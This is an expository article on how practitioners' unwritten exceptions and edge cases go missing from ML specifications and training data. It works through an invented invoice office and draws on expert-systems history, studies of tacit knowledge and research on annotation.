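# Eliciting unwritten exceptions and edge cases before training a machine-learning system

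## What the specification gap is

A machine-learning system's specification is everything its builders supply to define the task: written rules, labelled examples, reward signals (scores that steer the system during training), prompt instructions, and the tests it must pass before anyone may use it. People who already do the task usually know more than the specification contains. They handle some cases differently from the written rule, for reasons that no document records, and a system built from the documents will tend to get those cases wrong. The specification gap is the set of cases where the specification gives no answer, or gives one that competent practitioners would not give. Elicitation means drawing out what those practitioners know and want by interviewing them, watching them work or studying their past decisions. Doing this before training gives builders a chance to narrow the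 gap before the system makes any decisions.

### An invoice office

An invented firm receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and wants a system to decide which ones to pay. Its written rule is to pay any invoice whose total is within 2% of the purchase order and reject the rest. The firm's clerks follow this rule for 9,500 invoices but treat the other 500 differently, for reasons nobody has written down. For example, hauliers add a fuel surcharge that varies with the price of diesel, so their invoices come in 3% to 6% above the order, and the clerks pay them anyway. One supplier sometimes re-sends old invoices under new numbers. These match an order exactly, but the clerks hold them because the firm has already paid.

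Real accounts offices depend on the same kind of knowledge. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, recorded a clerk and her supervisor at work in the accounting office of a large corporation. The office's seven-step procedure centered on matching the purchase order, the receiving department's record of what arrived, and the supplier's invoice. Then a past-due invoice came in for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order, and the purchase order was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had arrived, but the file of paid invoices covered only items 3 and 8, and the supplier insisted that this bill was the last. Four items had therefore been delivered but apparently never billed.

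The clerk and her supervisor searched the files until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was page two of a longer invoice. The tax on it, $117, was too high for the goods on that page. Page one must have billed the four missing items, and the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to call the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for page one. The seven steps don't include checking a tax total for signs of a lost page.

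What the clerk used is tacit knowledge: what people use in their work but have not stated, whether because they cannot, do not notice it or choose not to. (The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowing in the 1950s, had mainly the "cannot" in mind. For someone building a system the other two matter just as much, since the knowledge is missing either way.)

An exception is a case in which the usual rule does not apply and practitioners do something else. The haulier's surcharge is an exception, even though it is routine and the clerks settle such invoices without hesitation. An edge case is a rare or borderline input, whether or not anyone has an established way of handling it. An example is an invoice that is 1.99% over its order before currency conversion and 2.01% over after it, when no clerk has ever had to decide which figure counts. Asking the clerks for their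 usual practice will not help, because they have none. The two categories overlap, since some exceptions are rare, but they call for different work because somebody already knows how to handle an exception, while the firm may have to decide for the first time how to handle an edge case.

Exception handling begins once someone has recognised a case as an exception. Often the right response is escalation, which means passing the case to a person. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, quotes an account of a system at the drug maker Eli Lilly that took over one specialist's routine monitoring of fermentation tanks and saved him 40 hours a month. The system paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or could not determine whether a tank had one. Such escalation depends on recognition, so the invoice system cannot pass a re-sent invoice to a clerk if everything in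 its specification marks that invoice as ordinary.

### How large the gap is and what it costs

Let x be a case drawn at random from those the system will meet in use. Write S(x) for the action the specification calls for and E(x) for what competent practitioners would do. The size of the gap is then a probability:

G = P( S(x) is undefined, or S(x) ≠ E(x) )

Both halves of that definition occur in office work. *A Commitment-Based Framework For Describing Informal Cooperative Work* (Fikes, 1981) describes an attempt at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center to automate office work on the theory that procedures are like programs and clerks execute them. The theory failed on ordinary cases. Sometimes the procedure had no step for the situation, as when a vendor claimed to have delivered goods but nobody could find a record of their arrival. Sometimes it required something impossible, such as meeting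 a deadline that had already passed. Sometimes it prescribed a workable method when the worker had a better one available. S(x) is undefined only in the first kind of case. In the other two, the procedure gives an answer, but a competent worker does something else.

In the invoice office, S(x) is always defined because "reject the rest" covers every other invoice. The gap therefore consists entirely of disagreement, with G = 500/10,000 = 0.05. Catch-all clauses like this make a gap harder to notice because the system never stops for lack of an instruction.

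Suppose the trained system reproduces the written rule perfectly. It scores 95% when tested against what the clerks actually did, but mishandles all 500 exceptional invoices. A system that made its mistakes at random would also score 95%, with about 475 errors on ordinary invoices and 25 on exceptional ones, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two systems. The tests are also part of the specification and can omit the same exceptions as the written rule. If the testers label their test invoices by applying that rule, the first system scores 100%.

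Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. The expected cost of the gap is a sum over the types of exception, where nᵢ is how often type i turns up in a month and cᵢ is the average cost of getting one wrong:

C = Σ nᵢ × cᵢ

(This assumes that the system gets every exception wrong. If it gets some right, multiply each term by the error rate for that type.) With invented figures for the firm:

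| Exception and what the clerks do | Invoices a month | Cost per error | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulier adds a fuel surcharge; clerks pay | 380 | $10 | $3,800 |
| Steel billed by actual weight; clerks check the delivery ticket and pay | 100 | $25 | $2,500 |
| Old invoice re-sent under a new number; clerks hold it | 19 | $400 | $7,600 |
| Supplier's bank details have changed; clerks phone before paying | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
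| Total | 500 | | $33,900 |

Most changes of bank details are genuine. The $20,000 average assumes that one in five is fraudulent and that each fraud takes $100,000. On those figures, invoices with changed bank details account for 59% of the cost, though they make up only one invoice in 10,000. If the builders teach the system about fuel surcharges, its score rises from 95% to 98.8% and the cost falls by 11%. If they instead teach it to stop for changed bank details, the score rises only to 95.01%, but the cost falls by more than half.

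The formula is limited to types that someone already knows about, because they have to enter each type's frequency and cost. The table would therefore be empty before elicitation, and it may still lack the most important type afterwards.

### From practice to use

An exception starts as something a person does and has to travel some distance to affect what a model does. For the fuel surcharge the route looks like this:

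1. Practice: the clerks pay hauliers' invoices that are up to 6% over.
2. Account: a clerk describes the job to an analyst, and either mentions the hauliers or doesn't.
3. Written requirements: the analyst turns the clerk's account into a document.
4. Labelling guide: someone condenses the document into instructions for annotators, the people who label training and test examples.
5. Data or prompt: the annotators label past invoices "pay" or "reject", or a developer writes the rule into the instructions of an existing model.
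6. Trained model: the system generalises from what it received. Where several behaviours fit that material equally well (a state known as underspecification), nothing in the specification settles which one the firm gets.
7. Use: a haulier's invoice arrives, and the system pays it or rejects it.

People at each stage work only from what the previous stage passed on, so an annotator who has never met the clerks cannot restore what the analyst left out.

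The firm can skip the account and the documents and train on the clerks' past decisions instead. This helps a lot with surcharges, since the file contains hundreds of paid invoices that break the 2% rule. It helps less where the record omits the work behind a decision. In the office that Suchman studied, once the staff had established that a bill was legitimate, they paid it as though the record were complete and filled in the missing documents afterwards. She regarded producing an orderly record as part of the job, not as faking. But a system later trained on that file would have a matching purchase order, receipt and invoice as its data, with no trace of the search that justified the payment.

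*Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, can help locate a fault in this chain. It uses "specification" more narrowly, for the intended relation between a software component's inputs and outputs, and sets two conditions for a sound system. The specification, together with some assumptions about the world, must guarantee what people need, and the implementation must satisfy the specification. A model that rejects every surcharge meets the second condition but not the first. According to the chapter, engineers focus mostly on the second, which has plenty of testing tools, although wrong assumptions seem to be the more pressing problem in discussions of safety. The chapter also faults a taste for elegant abstractions. For example, tremors from Parkinson's disease may upset the motion sensor readings of a smartwatch that detects falls, and designers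 may discard the tremors as an inconvenient special case.

### Knowledge acquisition in expert systems

Builders of expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists, ran into this problem decades ago. Writing those rules became a new occupation in the 1970s. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) described the "knowledge engineer", who had to acquire an expert's knowledge, represent it and put it to use. The first step, which became known as knowledge acquisition, was slower than the other two.

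The builders of DENDRAL, a program that worked out chemical structures, had noticed this gap by 1970. *Knowledge Engineering*, an account by the team behind DENDRAL and MYCIN, a program that advised on infectious diseases, describes how they gave their early programs only the knowledge they thought the programs would need, and new test cases kept exposing missing items. With MYCIN, they settled into a loop in which the expert proposed a rule, the engineer added it and re-ran old cases to check for damage, and the expert tried new cases until something went wrong. The team once counted how often each rule fired and found some that never succeeded on any test case. A few of these contained mistakes. Others covered very unusual circumstances, and the team left them alone, reasoning that much of the expertise lay in such rules.

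The best numbers on the specification gap come from R1, a program that checked customers' orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation, added missing parts and worked out how the components fitted together. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) reports that the first version, built from two manuals and conversations with an engineer, had about 250 rules and configured simple orders correctly. Five months later R1 had about 750 rules, and McDermott remarked with surprise that it needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. The ratio is rough, because some of the new rules covered whole types of component that the first version had ignored, and a later rewrite cut the total to about 500, partly by removing redundancy.

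The experts found mistakes in R1's output and explained them, and each explanation brought up several other rules they associated with the same situation. They were unreliable when asked directly. On two subtasks, they "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had told McDermott everything relevant. He concluded that experts could apparently supply this knowledge only when they could see from a program's mistakes what was lacking.

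Formal testing did not reveal every exception either. Six experts examined R1's work on 50 orders, found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and judged the program ready for regular use. Between May and December 1980, the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders it processed. Bad data and misunderstandings caused many of these problems, and incomplete knowledge caused about a fifth. One complaint was that R1 added necessary parts that were missing from an order, a feature its builders had regarded as a main reason for having the program. The plant instead assembled what it could without adding parts, and meanwhile asked the customer whether to add the missing ones or ship the leftover components as spares. Roughly 20% of orders were incomplete, yet the builders did not learn of this exception until July 1980, half a year after R1 had gone into regular use.

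By the mid-1980s, knowledge acquisition was a popular research field. Gaines, who co-founded its main workshop in 1986, planned for about 40 specialists and received some 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend. Meanwhile, other researchers were trying to do without interviewing experts. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimated that interviewing produced a few rules per person per day, while a complex task could need hundreds or thousands. He proposed giving a program past cases with their correct answers and letting it construct the rules as a tree of yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests.

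Learning from examples removed much of the labour of writing rules, but an exception could still go missing if no example contained it. Quinlan warned that historical records may omit uncommon cases. His remedy was to have an expert pick a set of teaching examples by hand, including rare cases, which again relies on the expert's memory. He also described a failure that more data cannot repair. If two cases have identical values for every recorded attribute but belong in different classes, no rule built on those attributes can separate them. Suppose the invented firm's data hold only the order total and the invoice total. A haulier's invoice at 4% over and a stationer's invoice at 4% over are then the same case, so if the clerks pay one and reject the other, the learner has no way to find out why. Someone has to say that the type of supplier matters. Today's language models have brought back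 written instructions in the form of prompts, so a current project can lose an exception through either its instructions or its examples.

### When practice is wrong

All of this treats what practitioners do as the standard, but practitioners sometimes make mistakes. The experts who checked R1's configurations expected the program to do better than the people it replaced, because people's attention lapses. People can also make mistakes out of habit. For example, if 40 of the 380 surcharge invoices came from a haulier whose contract fixes its price, the haulier would have no right to a surcharge, but the clerks might still pay it because they pay all the others.

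The definition of the gap therefore refers to what competent practitioners would do, not what the staff did last month. The clerks were wrong to depart from the written rule on those 40 invoices, so the true gap is 460 invoices, or 4.6%. A system trained on the clerks' decisions would learn to overpay that haulier, and a test labelled from the same decisions would mark a correct rejection as an error. Someone with authority over the work therefore has to decide whether the firm wants to keep each exception that elicitation finds.

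## Why experienced workers leave exceptions out of their accounts

The experts who assured McDermott that they had told him everything about two of R1's subtasks were wrong, but probably sincere. Experienced workers leave exceptions out of their accounts for at least four reasons. Long practice can make a skill automatic, so they no longer notice parts of what they do. An exception may seem too ordinary to mention. They may remember it only when they see such a case. They may also withhold it on purpose, because it breaks a rule or because knowing it makes them hard to replace. The same worker can leave out different exceptions for different reasons, so a question that brings out one may not bring out the others.

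### Skill that has become automatic

People who repeat a task for years stop attending to its steps and then have trouble reporting them. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much surgeons omit when they teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation at the University of Southern California in 2010 and transcribed what the experts said. They then interviewed the same three using cognitive task analysis, a structured method that probes for the cues and decisions behind skilled work. They also interviewed three other surgeons this way, drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, and checked the transcripts against it.

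| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The surgeons explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions on the list. At the start of the interview, when they described the operation without prompting, they covered an average of 20 of the 46 steps, or 44%. Prompting raised the average to 31 steps, or 66%.

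With only three surgeons, one unusually terse teacher could shift every average. The figure for decisions, the steps most like exceptions, rests on the least data. The three surgeons had five decisions each to mention, and they omitted 11 of the 15. The comparison also used transcripts, so a step that a surgeon demonstrated silently would probably count as omitted. An analyst working from the transcript could not learn that step, though a student in the room might have.

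The researchers attribute such omissions to automatic knowledge. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* states that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of critical decisions, and it also treats the missing knowledge as mostly unconscious. The results of the cricothyrotomy study only partly fit that explanation. When prompted, the surgeons could describe about 11 of the 26 steps they had first left out, so the obstacle for those steps was that nobody had asked the right question.

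Even when prompted, the average surgeon still didn't mention 15 steps, a third of the list. Surgeons differ in technique, so some of the 15 may be steps that a given surgeon doesn't perform. If so, 66% understates how much surgeons can report about their own work. But the list came from what surgeons had said in interviews, so it lacks any step that all of them left out, and 66% is too high if there are such steps.

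Interviewing more people helps only if they leave out different things. If three surgeons each independently missed a third of the steps, only about one step in 27 would be missed by all three. But if practice has made the same steps automatic for everyone, the second and third interviews would add nothing.

### Which tacit knowledge people can put into words

Polanyi stated the general claim in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a face among a thousand without being able to say how. He also noted that the police could learn a good deal from a witness by offering pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. The witness could do this without explaining how she matched a picture to the face she remembered, which she still could not do.

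If every exception were like a face, interviewing would have little to offer. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge according to what prevents people from stating it, and his division gives a more encouraging picture:

- Relational tacit knowledge could go into words if someone made the effort. It stays unstated because of how people deal with one another. For example, they keep secrets, or they don't realise what a listener lacks.
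- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as in riding a bicycle. The rider cannot describe it, though scientists who studied riders could in principle do so.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Collins's example is the rules of a language, and he sees no way to make such knowledge explicit.

All four exceptions in the invented firm's table are relational. For example, any of the clerks could say in one sentence, "Pay hauliers up to 6% over, because of the fuel surcharge." Most office exceptions that people already handle in a settled way are probably relational too, because staff have to teach them to new colleagues.

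Somatic knowledge matters more in surgery, or in a factory where an inspector can feel that a surface is wrong. A learning system doesn't always need experts to put such knowledge into words. Nobody can say exactly how they recognise a face, yet developers have trained programs to do it from labelled photographs. But the system's input has to contain the cue the expert relies on. If a surgeon decides by the pressure under a fingertip, a video of the operation will not capture that cue, however carefully someone labels it.

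Collective knowledge matters for exceptions that have not arisen yet. Suppose a port strike leads suppliers to bill for storage for the first time. The clerks will judge which charges are reasonable by a general sense of fair dealing, but no list they dictated last year will mention storage. Fikes and Henderson (1980) argued that carrying out office procedures takes planning and problem solving, and that people do this against an "inherently open-ended body of world knowledge". Suchman likewise called removing the incompleteness of written procedures an endless task, because people must work out what any rule means in each case. If she is right, elicitation can collect the exceptions people have already made, but not the judgment they will use to make new ones.

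### Exceptions too ordinary to mention

Someone describing a job has to guess what the listener doesn't know. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) raises this difficulty for coaching, where an expert may need an accurate picture of how a novice understands the task. A clerk describing her work to an analyst faces it too. If she has paid fuel surcharges every day for ten years, she may no longer think of them as exceptions, and will describe the whole job as "paying the hauliers".

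Even the word "procedure" can mislead. Suchman observed that computer scientists use it for a fixed sequence of steps, while office workers mean something closer to "an unelaborated, partial inventory of available courses and desired outcomes". In the accounting office she studied, the procedure specified the desired result, a file that an outside auditor could read as orderly, but not how the staff should produce it. A clerk who recites the seven steps when asked for the procedure has therefore answered the question correctly as she understands it.

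Problems were routine in that office. While the clerk and her supervisor were looking for the missing purchase order, the supervisor asked whether it might be in "that problem pile up there", and the clerk fetched a stack of papers from a shelf. Suchman worked from audio recordings of such conversations because people tend to clean up events when they reconstruct them in an interview, and to leave out details like the pile on the shelf.

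Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, measured how common exceptions were at a Fortune 100 manufacturer of large electronic systems, where about 100,000 orders a year passed from sales to manufacturing. The company intended its software to handle most of this work with limited help, but it employed 100 order processors to check the results. Strong and Miller interviewed six people who knew the process well, watched the work for eight days, and used records covering about 1,000 orders.

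They found eight major types of exception. Three types affected only 1% or 2% of orders. The other five affected between 10% and 100%, so every order needed a person to intervene at some point. Even after all this checking, 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, left the process with an exception that nobody had caught. People discovered these problems in the factory or at the customer's site. Some customers received machines that did not work because they were configured incorrectly.

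These rates depend on a broad definition. Strong and Miller counted any case the computer systems could not process correctly without a person, which includes a missing address as well as a justified departure from a rule. They also studied only one company. But their definition suits someone about to automate a job, because it covers all the work people do to make the existing system's output usable.

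The order processors did some of that work on every order. One program chose a factory for each component from a table, but it did not account for the rule that components sharing a cabinet had to come from the same factory. The order processors therefore read every line of every order and overrode the program where necessary. They did this fairly quickly because they knew what mistakes it made. They considered these corrections part of processing an order, so an analyst who asked them for "exceptions" might instead hear about an unusual event, such as last year's flood.

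### Knowledge that a case brings to mind

R1's experts supplied knowledge more readily when correcting the program's mistakes than when answering questions. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, offered an explanation based on the difficulty of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a program that added clinical comments to patients' laboratory reports. They argued that experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it, and that the justification varies markedly with the context in which someone asks for it. The justification is accurate and adequate in that context, but problems arise when an engineer stores it as a general rule without the context.

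Suppose an analyst asks one of the invented firm's clerks why she paid a haulier's invoice that was 4% over the order. If the next invoice on her desk is 20% over, she may answer that 4% is small. If the next one is the stationer's, which she has rejected although it is also 4% over, she will explain that hauliers add a fuel surcharge. Both answers are true, but a rule based on the first would also allow the stationer's invoice.

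Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, illustrates the same point with animals. An expert shown only a frog and a leopard can identify the frog by its croak. Toads also croak, so when one is added, the expert has to name a feature that distinguishes it from the frog, such as its short back legs. The expert already knew about toads' legs but had not needed that knowledge to tell a frog from a leopard.

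In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton likewise describe experts as usually good at judging cases but poor at stating knowledge in the abstract. They worked on ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert adds a rule whenever the system gets a case wrong. In one version, the expert must choose features that distinguish the new case from stored cases. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues report with some surprise that the expert's rule was precise enough after two or three of these comparisons. A few well-chosen contrasts may therefore draw out a condition that a general question would miss.

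Compton and Jansen's "never" goes further than their evidence. They drew the conclusion from maintaining one system and ran no experiment to separate justifying a decision from reporting how it was made. That would be difficult, because an interviewer who hears a reason cannot tell whether the speaker used it in making the decision. Richards adds that experts' mental models may not match how they really solve problems. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, which assessed the wider school of thought that includes this argument, concluded that the tools built on it, including ripple-down rules, still needed an experimental test. A later book, *Ripple-Down Rules*, still maintains that people never really explain how they reach a conclusion.

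The reasons people give depend on what they are comparing, which is enough to explain why exceptions go missing. A worker may not mention an exception until a suitable case brings it up. The surgeons' results are at least consistent with this, since prompting produced steps they had left out in free recall.

Cases work best when they resemble something the expert has dealt with. Compton and colleagues found that experts' answers became rather speculative when the data fell outside their experience. An analyst could invent an invoice in a currency the firm has never used and ask a clerk what she would do. She would probably answer, but she would be guessing, and the analyst could easily record her guess as established practice.

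### Deliberate silence

Some people remember an exception but prefer to keep it off the record. At the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied, official policy was to treat all customers equally and process orders in the sequence they arrived. In practice, salespeople telephoned to ask for priority, and the order processor decided based on the customer, the value of the order, and previous dealings with that salesperson. Order processors also knew from experience which customers were important, though nobody had written this down.

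Writing down the list would have documented a breach of the equal-treatment policy. The staff were not especially secretive about it, since Strong and Miller heard about it and novices could learn what they needed by asking. But an analyst who relied on the company's documents would have found a simple queue, and one who introduced himself as working for senior management might have been told the same in interviews.

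Workarounds can also leave false information in the data. Strong and Miller cite an earlier study of engineers who had learned to enter "incorrect" parameters so that a computer system would give them correct results. An engineer who explains this to an analyst admits to putting false values in the company's records. If the engineer says nothing, anyone who later trains a system on those records will assume the values are correct.

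Experienced workers may also keep quiet to protect their jobs. Expert order processors got through 1.5 times as many orders as novices, who spent more time searching for ways to resolve complex cases. Some of what made the experts faster was undocumented, so an expert who explained it all to the builders of an automated system would give away part of what made her valuable. Richards lists unwillingness, unavailability and inability among the recognised reasons why experts do not articulate what they know. It is hard to establish how often experts are unwilling because they fear for their jobs, since those who hide knowledge for that reason also have a reason to hide their motive.

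### Exceptions that come from a conflict

In all of these cases the expert has an answer to give, even if it takes some effort to obtain. Strong and Miller also found exceptions for which the company had no agreed answer. They set out five perspectives on exceptions, three about causes and two about what to do:

| Perspective | Concerned with | View of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random event | Cause | Exceptions are rare and unpredictable, like fires and computer breakdowns |
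| Error | Cause | Staff make mistakes, designers build the process badly, or the organisation changes and its software does not |
| Political system | Cause | Departments have conflicting goals, and exceptions serve goals that the software neglects |
| Total quality management | Remedy | Managers should find the root causes of frequent or costly exceptions and remove them |
| Human-computer system | Remedy | Many exceptions are legitimate special cases, and people need good support to handle them |

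Strong and Miller set aside the view that exceptions are random events, because earlier research had shown that they are frequent. Errors caused many of the exceptions they saw. For example, the program that assigned components to factories had worked correctly when it was installed, but the company had since added some factories and merged others. In a case like that, it makes sense to remove the cause, and updating the software would spare the order processors a daily chore.

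The political perspective better explained "soft" orders. These named the right product but lacked details such as the options the customer wanted, and some were only a salesperson's guess at what a customer would buy, made before the customer had agreed. Official policy allowed sales to submit only complete and correct orders. But salespeople had revenue targets, and an early order secured a place in the production pipeline. Manufacturing wanted smooth production without late changes, but when it was short of work, it too had reason to start on incomplete orders. Strong and Miller thought that if manufacturing had enforced the policy, sales would have filled in inaccurate details and changed them later.

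Management built the official rules into the software, including one that barred customers from changing an order within 30 days of delivery. Customers could always refuse a delivery, so the changes continued. The new controls only made each change take more time and staff.

If an analyst asks when an order is ready for the factory, a salesperson may say that it is ready once the product is clear, while a production planner may want every option confirmed. Both can be experienced, honest and accurate about how their department works, so better interviewing cannot settle this kind of conflict. The definition of the specification gap relied on E(x), what competent practitioners would do in case x. Here they would do different things, so there is no single E(x) to check the specification against. A system trained on past orders would learn some mixture of the two practices, depending on which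 department had got its way more often.

Management at the company helped by making a decision that both departments could accept. It added a code that marked an order as soft, so that sales could submit the order early and manufacturing knew not to rely on the details. It also capped priority orders at 10% of the total, which seemed acceptable to both. An analyst can write rules like these into a specification, but only after someone with authority over both departments has agreed to them.

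## How exceptions are lost between the expert and the training data

Suppose a clerk at the invented firm does tell the analyst about fuel surcharges. Her exception can still be lost at any of six later steps: scoping, requirements, the labelling guide, annotation, voting on the labels, and cleaning and sampling. If each step kept 90% of the exceptions that reached it, 53% (0.9⁶) would get into the training data. The 90% is made up, but at that rate a project loses almost half of the exceptions its experts described without anyone being especially careless.

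Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, call data problems that compound at later stages "data cascades". Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, lending and wildlife protection. The interviewees' work was based in or focused on India (23), the United States (16), and East or West Africa (14). Among them, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project.

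Some cascades, which 43.4% described, began because developers lacked knowledge of the field in which people would use the system. The developers had decided for themselves which data to discard and which values to correct, and they mostly learned of their mistakes after building the model, from clients or from poor performance. Cascades can also start without a lost exception. The most common trigger, which 54.7% reported, was trouble with the physical world, such as bad weather moving a traffic camera.

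### Scoping and accuracy targets

Teams often start with the common cases, which supply the most data and allow the quickest demonstration. The invoice firm could reasonably build a first version for the 95% of invoices that follow the written rule, as long as somebody lists the other kinds and the system can recognise them and pass them to a clerk. The exceptions are lost if the demonstration goes into service without that list.

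Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together (*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, 2021). Thirteen of the organisations built a model first and designed a product around it later, 13 started from the product, and two worked on both at once. Especially in the model-first projects, data scientists might receive only some data and a goal of predicting something accurately. One team did not know where its model was supposed to work, so it could not decide which data were in scope. The requirements that reached model teams rarely covered anything beyond accuracy and data security.

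An accuracy target does not specify which exceptions a system must handle. If the firm asks for 95% agreement with its clerks, a team can meet the target by using only the written rule and never learn about surcharges.

A target can also override a preference that people on the project hold. In *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) worked with three experts who had built an app that reminds people with type 2 diabetes to get up after sitting too long. The project manager said that a needless reminder, sent to someone already standing, did more damage than a missed one, because irritated users would lose interest in the app. That preference calls for high precision, meaning that a large share of reminders are justified. But the team had designed and evaluated its model for overall accuracy, which counts both mistakes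 equally. This was a single project, already late in development, but the preference came out in sessions of only an hour or two.

### From the expert to the labelling guide

Data scientists often struggle to get time with anyone who understands the data. Nahar and colleagues found that written documentation was almost never enough. One interviewee wanted a week or two with a single knowledgeable person, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it".

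When projects involve experts, they may use them narrowly. The developers in Sambasivan and colleagues' study mostly brought experts in to collect data or to work out what had gone wrong. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers on machine-learning systems and found that many never defined "expert". The papers rarely drew on knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification, and they tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, for example by having them label data. The review searched titles for phrases such as "domain expert", so it would have missed teams that worked closely with practitioners but didn't say so in the title. A label conveys much less than an explanation, since a clerk who marks a haulier's invoice "pay" applies the exception without recording what it is.

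Exceptions can be lost even when experts define the annotation requirements, rather than arriving late or only labelling the data. For *RE for AI in Practice*, a study of work on self-driving cars, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) conducted 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. They report that safety specialists, perception engineers and other domain experts typically define the annotation requirements in this industry, but gaps in the coverage of edge cases still came up in 16 of the 19 interviews.

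One reason exceptions are lost is the length of annotation guides, which often exceed 140 pages in this field. One interviewee thought it contradictory to ask for a concise guide that also covers every detail. Whoever shortens such a guide will probably keep the rules that apply to most images and cut the exceptions. Teams also revise guides after annotators run into a gap. Unless somebody sends the earlier batches back for correction, the dataset then contains both the old and new answers.

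More details are lost when requirements pass between companies. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) quotes a researcher as saying that carmakers define requirements but may not share them directly with suppliers, so annotators receive incomplete or altered instructions. Teams that label their own data can also lose details when they explain them in meetings without writing them down.

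Some of these gaps may not be lost exceptions. The interviewees used "edge case" broadly, and some of their examples, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, may have had no settled answer before the guide was written. The 16 interviews therefore show that incomplete guides are a common complaint, but not how many of the gaps an expert could have filled.

### Annotators without the context

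An annotator who knew the work could restore some of what a guide leaves out. But annotation pays badly, and the interviewees in Saeeda and colleagues' study said they could not attract domain experts and relied on people who needed extensive training. Some annotators also lacked basic information about the project, and told one machine-learning specialist that they could do better if they knew what the labels would be used to train. Nahar and colleagues heard of several labelling companies that received the same unclear specification and disagreed widely about the labels.

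Deadlines cause more exceptions to be lost. Saeeda and colleagues heard that annotators often skipped edge cases to meet quotas, and that one company had cut its manual checks from 10% to 5%. Reviewers who look for wrong labels can miss skipped images, because skipping an image doesn't produce a wrong label.

Even an annotator who recognises an exception may have nowhere to record it. One automotive team used a list of object types that came from the United States and did not include trams. The invoice firm would have the same problem if it offered its annotators only "pay" and "reject". When a supplier's bank details have changed, the clerks telephone the supplier before they decide, and annotators could not record that step with either label.

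### How voting can make labels worse

When annotators disagree, a project may keep the label that most of them chose. This is a good way to remove careless mistakes if most annotators are right, but when most of them don't know about an exception, voting removes the correct labels.

Suppose five annotators label each haulier's invoice and the guide doesn't mention surcharges. Each annotator applies the exception correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The majority label is right when at least three of the five are right:

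P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one annotator is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 94% |

At p = 0.3, the three terms come to 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002. A single annotator would label about 114 of the month's 380 surcharge invoices correctly. A majority vote among five annotators would get only about 62 right, for five times the work. Adding more annotators lowers accuracy further, and with 11 the majority would be right about 8% of the time.

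At least one of the five people gives the right answer on 83% of these invoices (1 − 0.7⁵). On 67%, one or two are right but are outvoted. If the firm stores all five votes instead of only the winning label, it keeps the evidence that these invoices were unusual, and somebody can ask the dissenters for their reasons.

Agreement between annotators is an equally poor guide here. One annotation specialist told Saeeda and colleagues that consensus is essential and that people labelling the same data should produce matching results. Two annotators with p = 0.3 agree on 58% of the surcharge invoices (0.3² + 0.7²). If neither has heard of a surcharge, they agree on all the invoices, so losing the annotators who know about hauliers could raise the firm's agreement score.

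Real annotators are not independent, because they share a guide and often the same training. If all five recognise the same 30% of invoices, perhaps because those have "fuel surcharge" printed on them, the majority is right 30% of the time and voting does no harm. If one is a former accounts clerk who recognises every surcharge and the other four recognise none, the majority is always wrong. The 16% is therefore an illustration, and to predict the effect of a vote, a project would need to know which annotators get which cases right.

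### Cleaning and sampling

Exceptions often look like errors. An engineer at the invoice firm might delete every payment more than 5% above its order, assuming that someone mistyped the total. That would remove payments with larger fuel surcharges. A routine search for duplicates might remove the old invoices that a supplier re-sends under new numbers, but the system needs those examples to learn to hold such invoices.

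Some odd decisions really are errors, and an engineer can mistake them for exceptions. A credit developer in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong 10% to 15% of the time, and that two people could disagree about whether to accept a claim. Nobody could go back and correct the record. An engineer who finds a strange decision in such a file cannot tell from the data whether it was an error or an exception.

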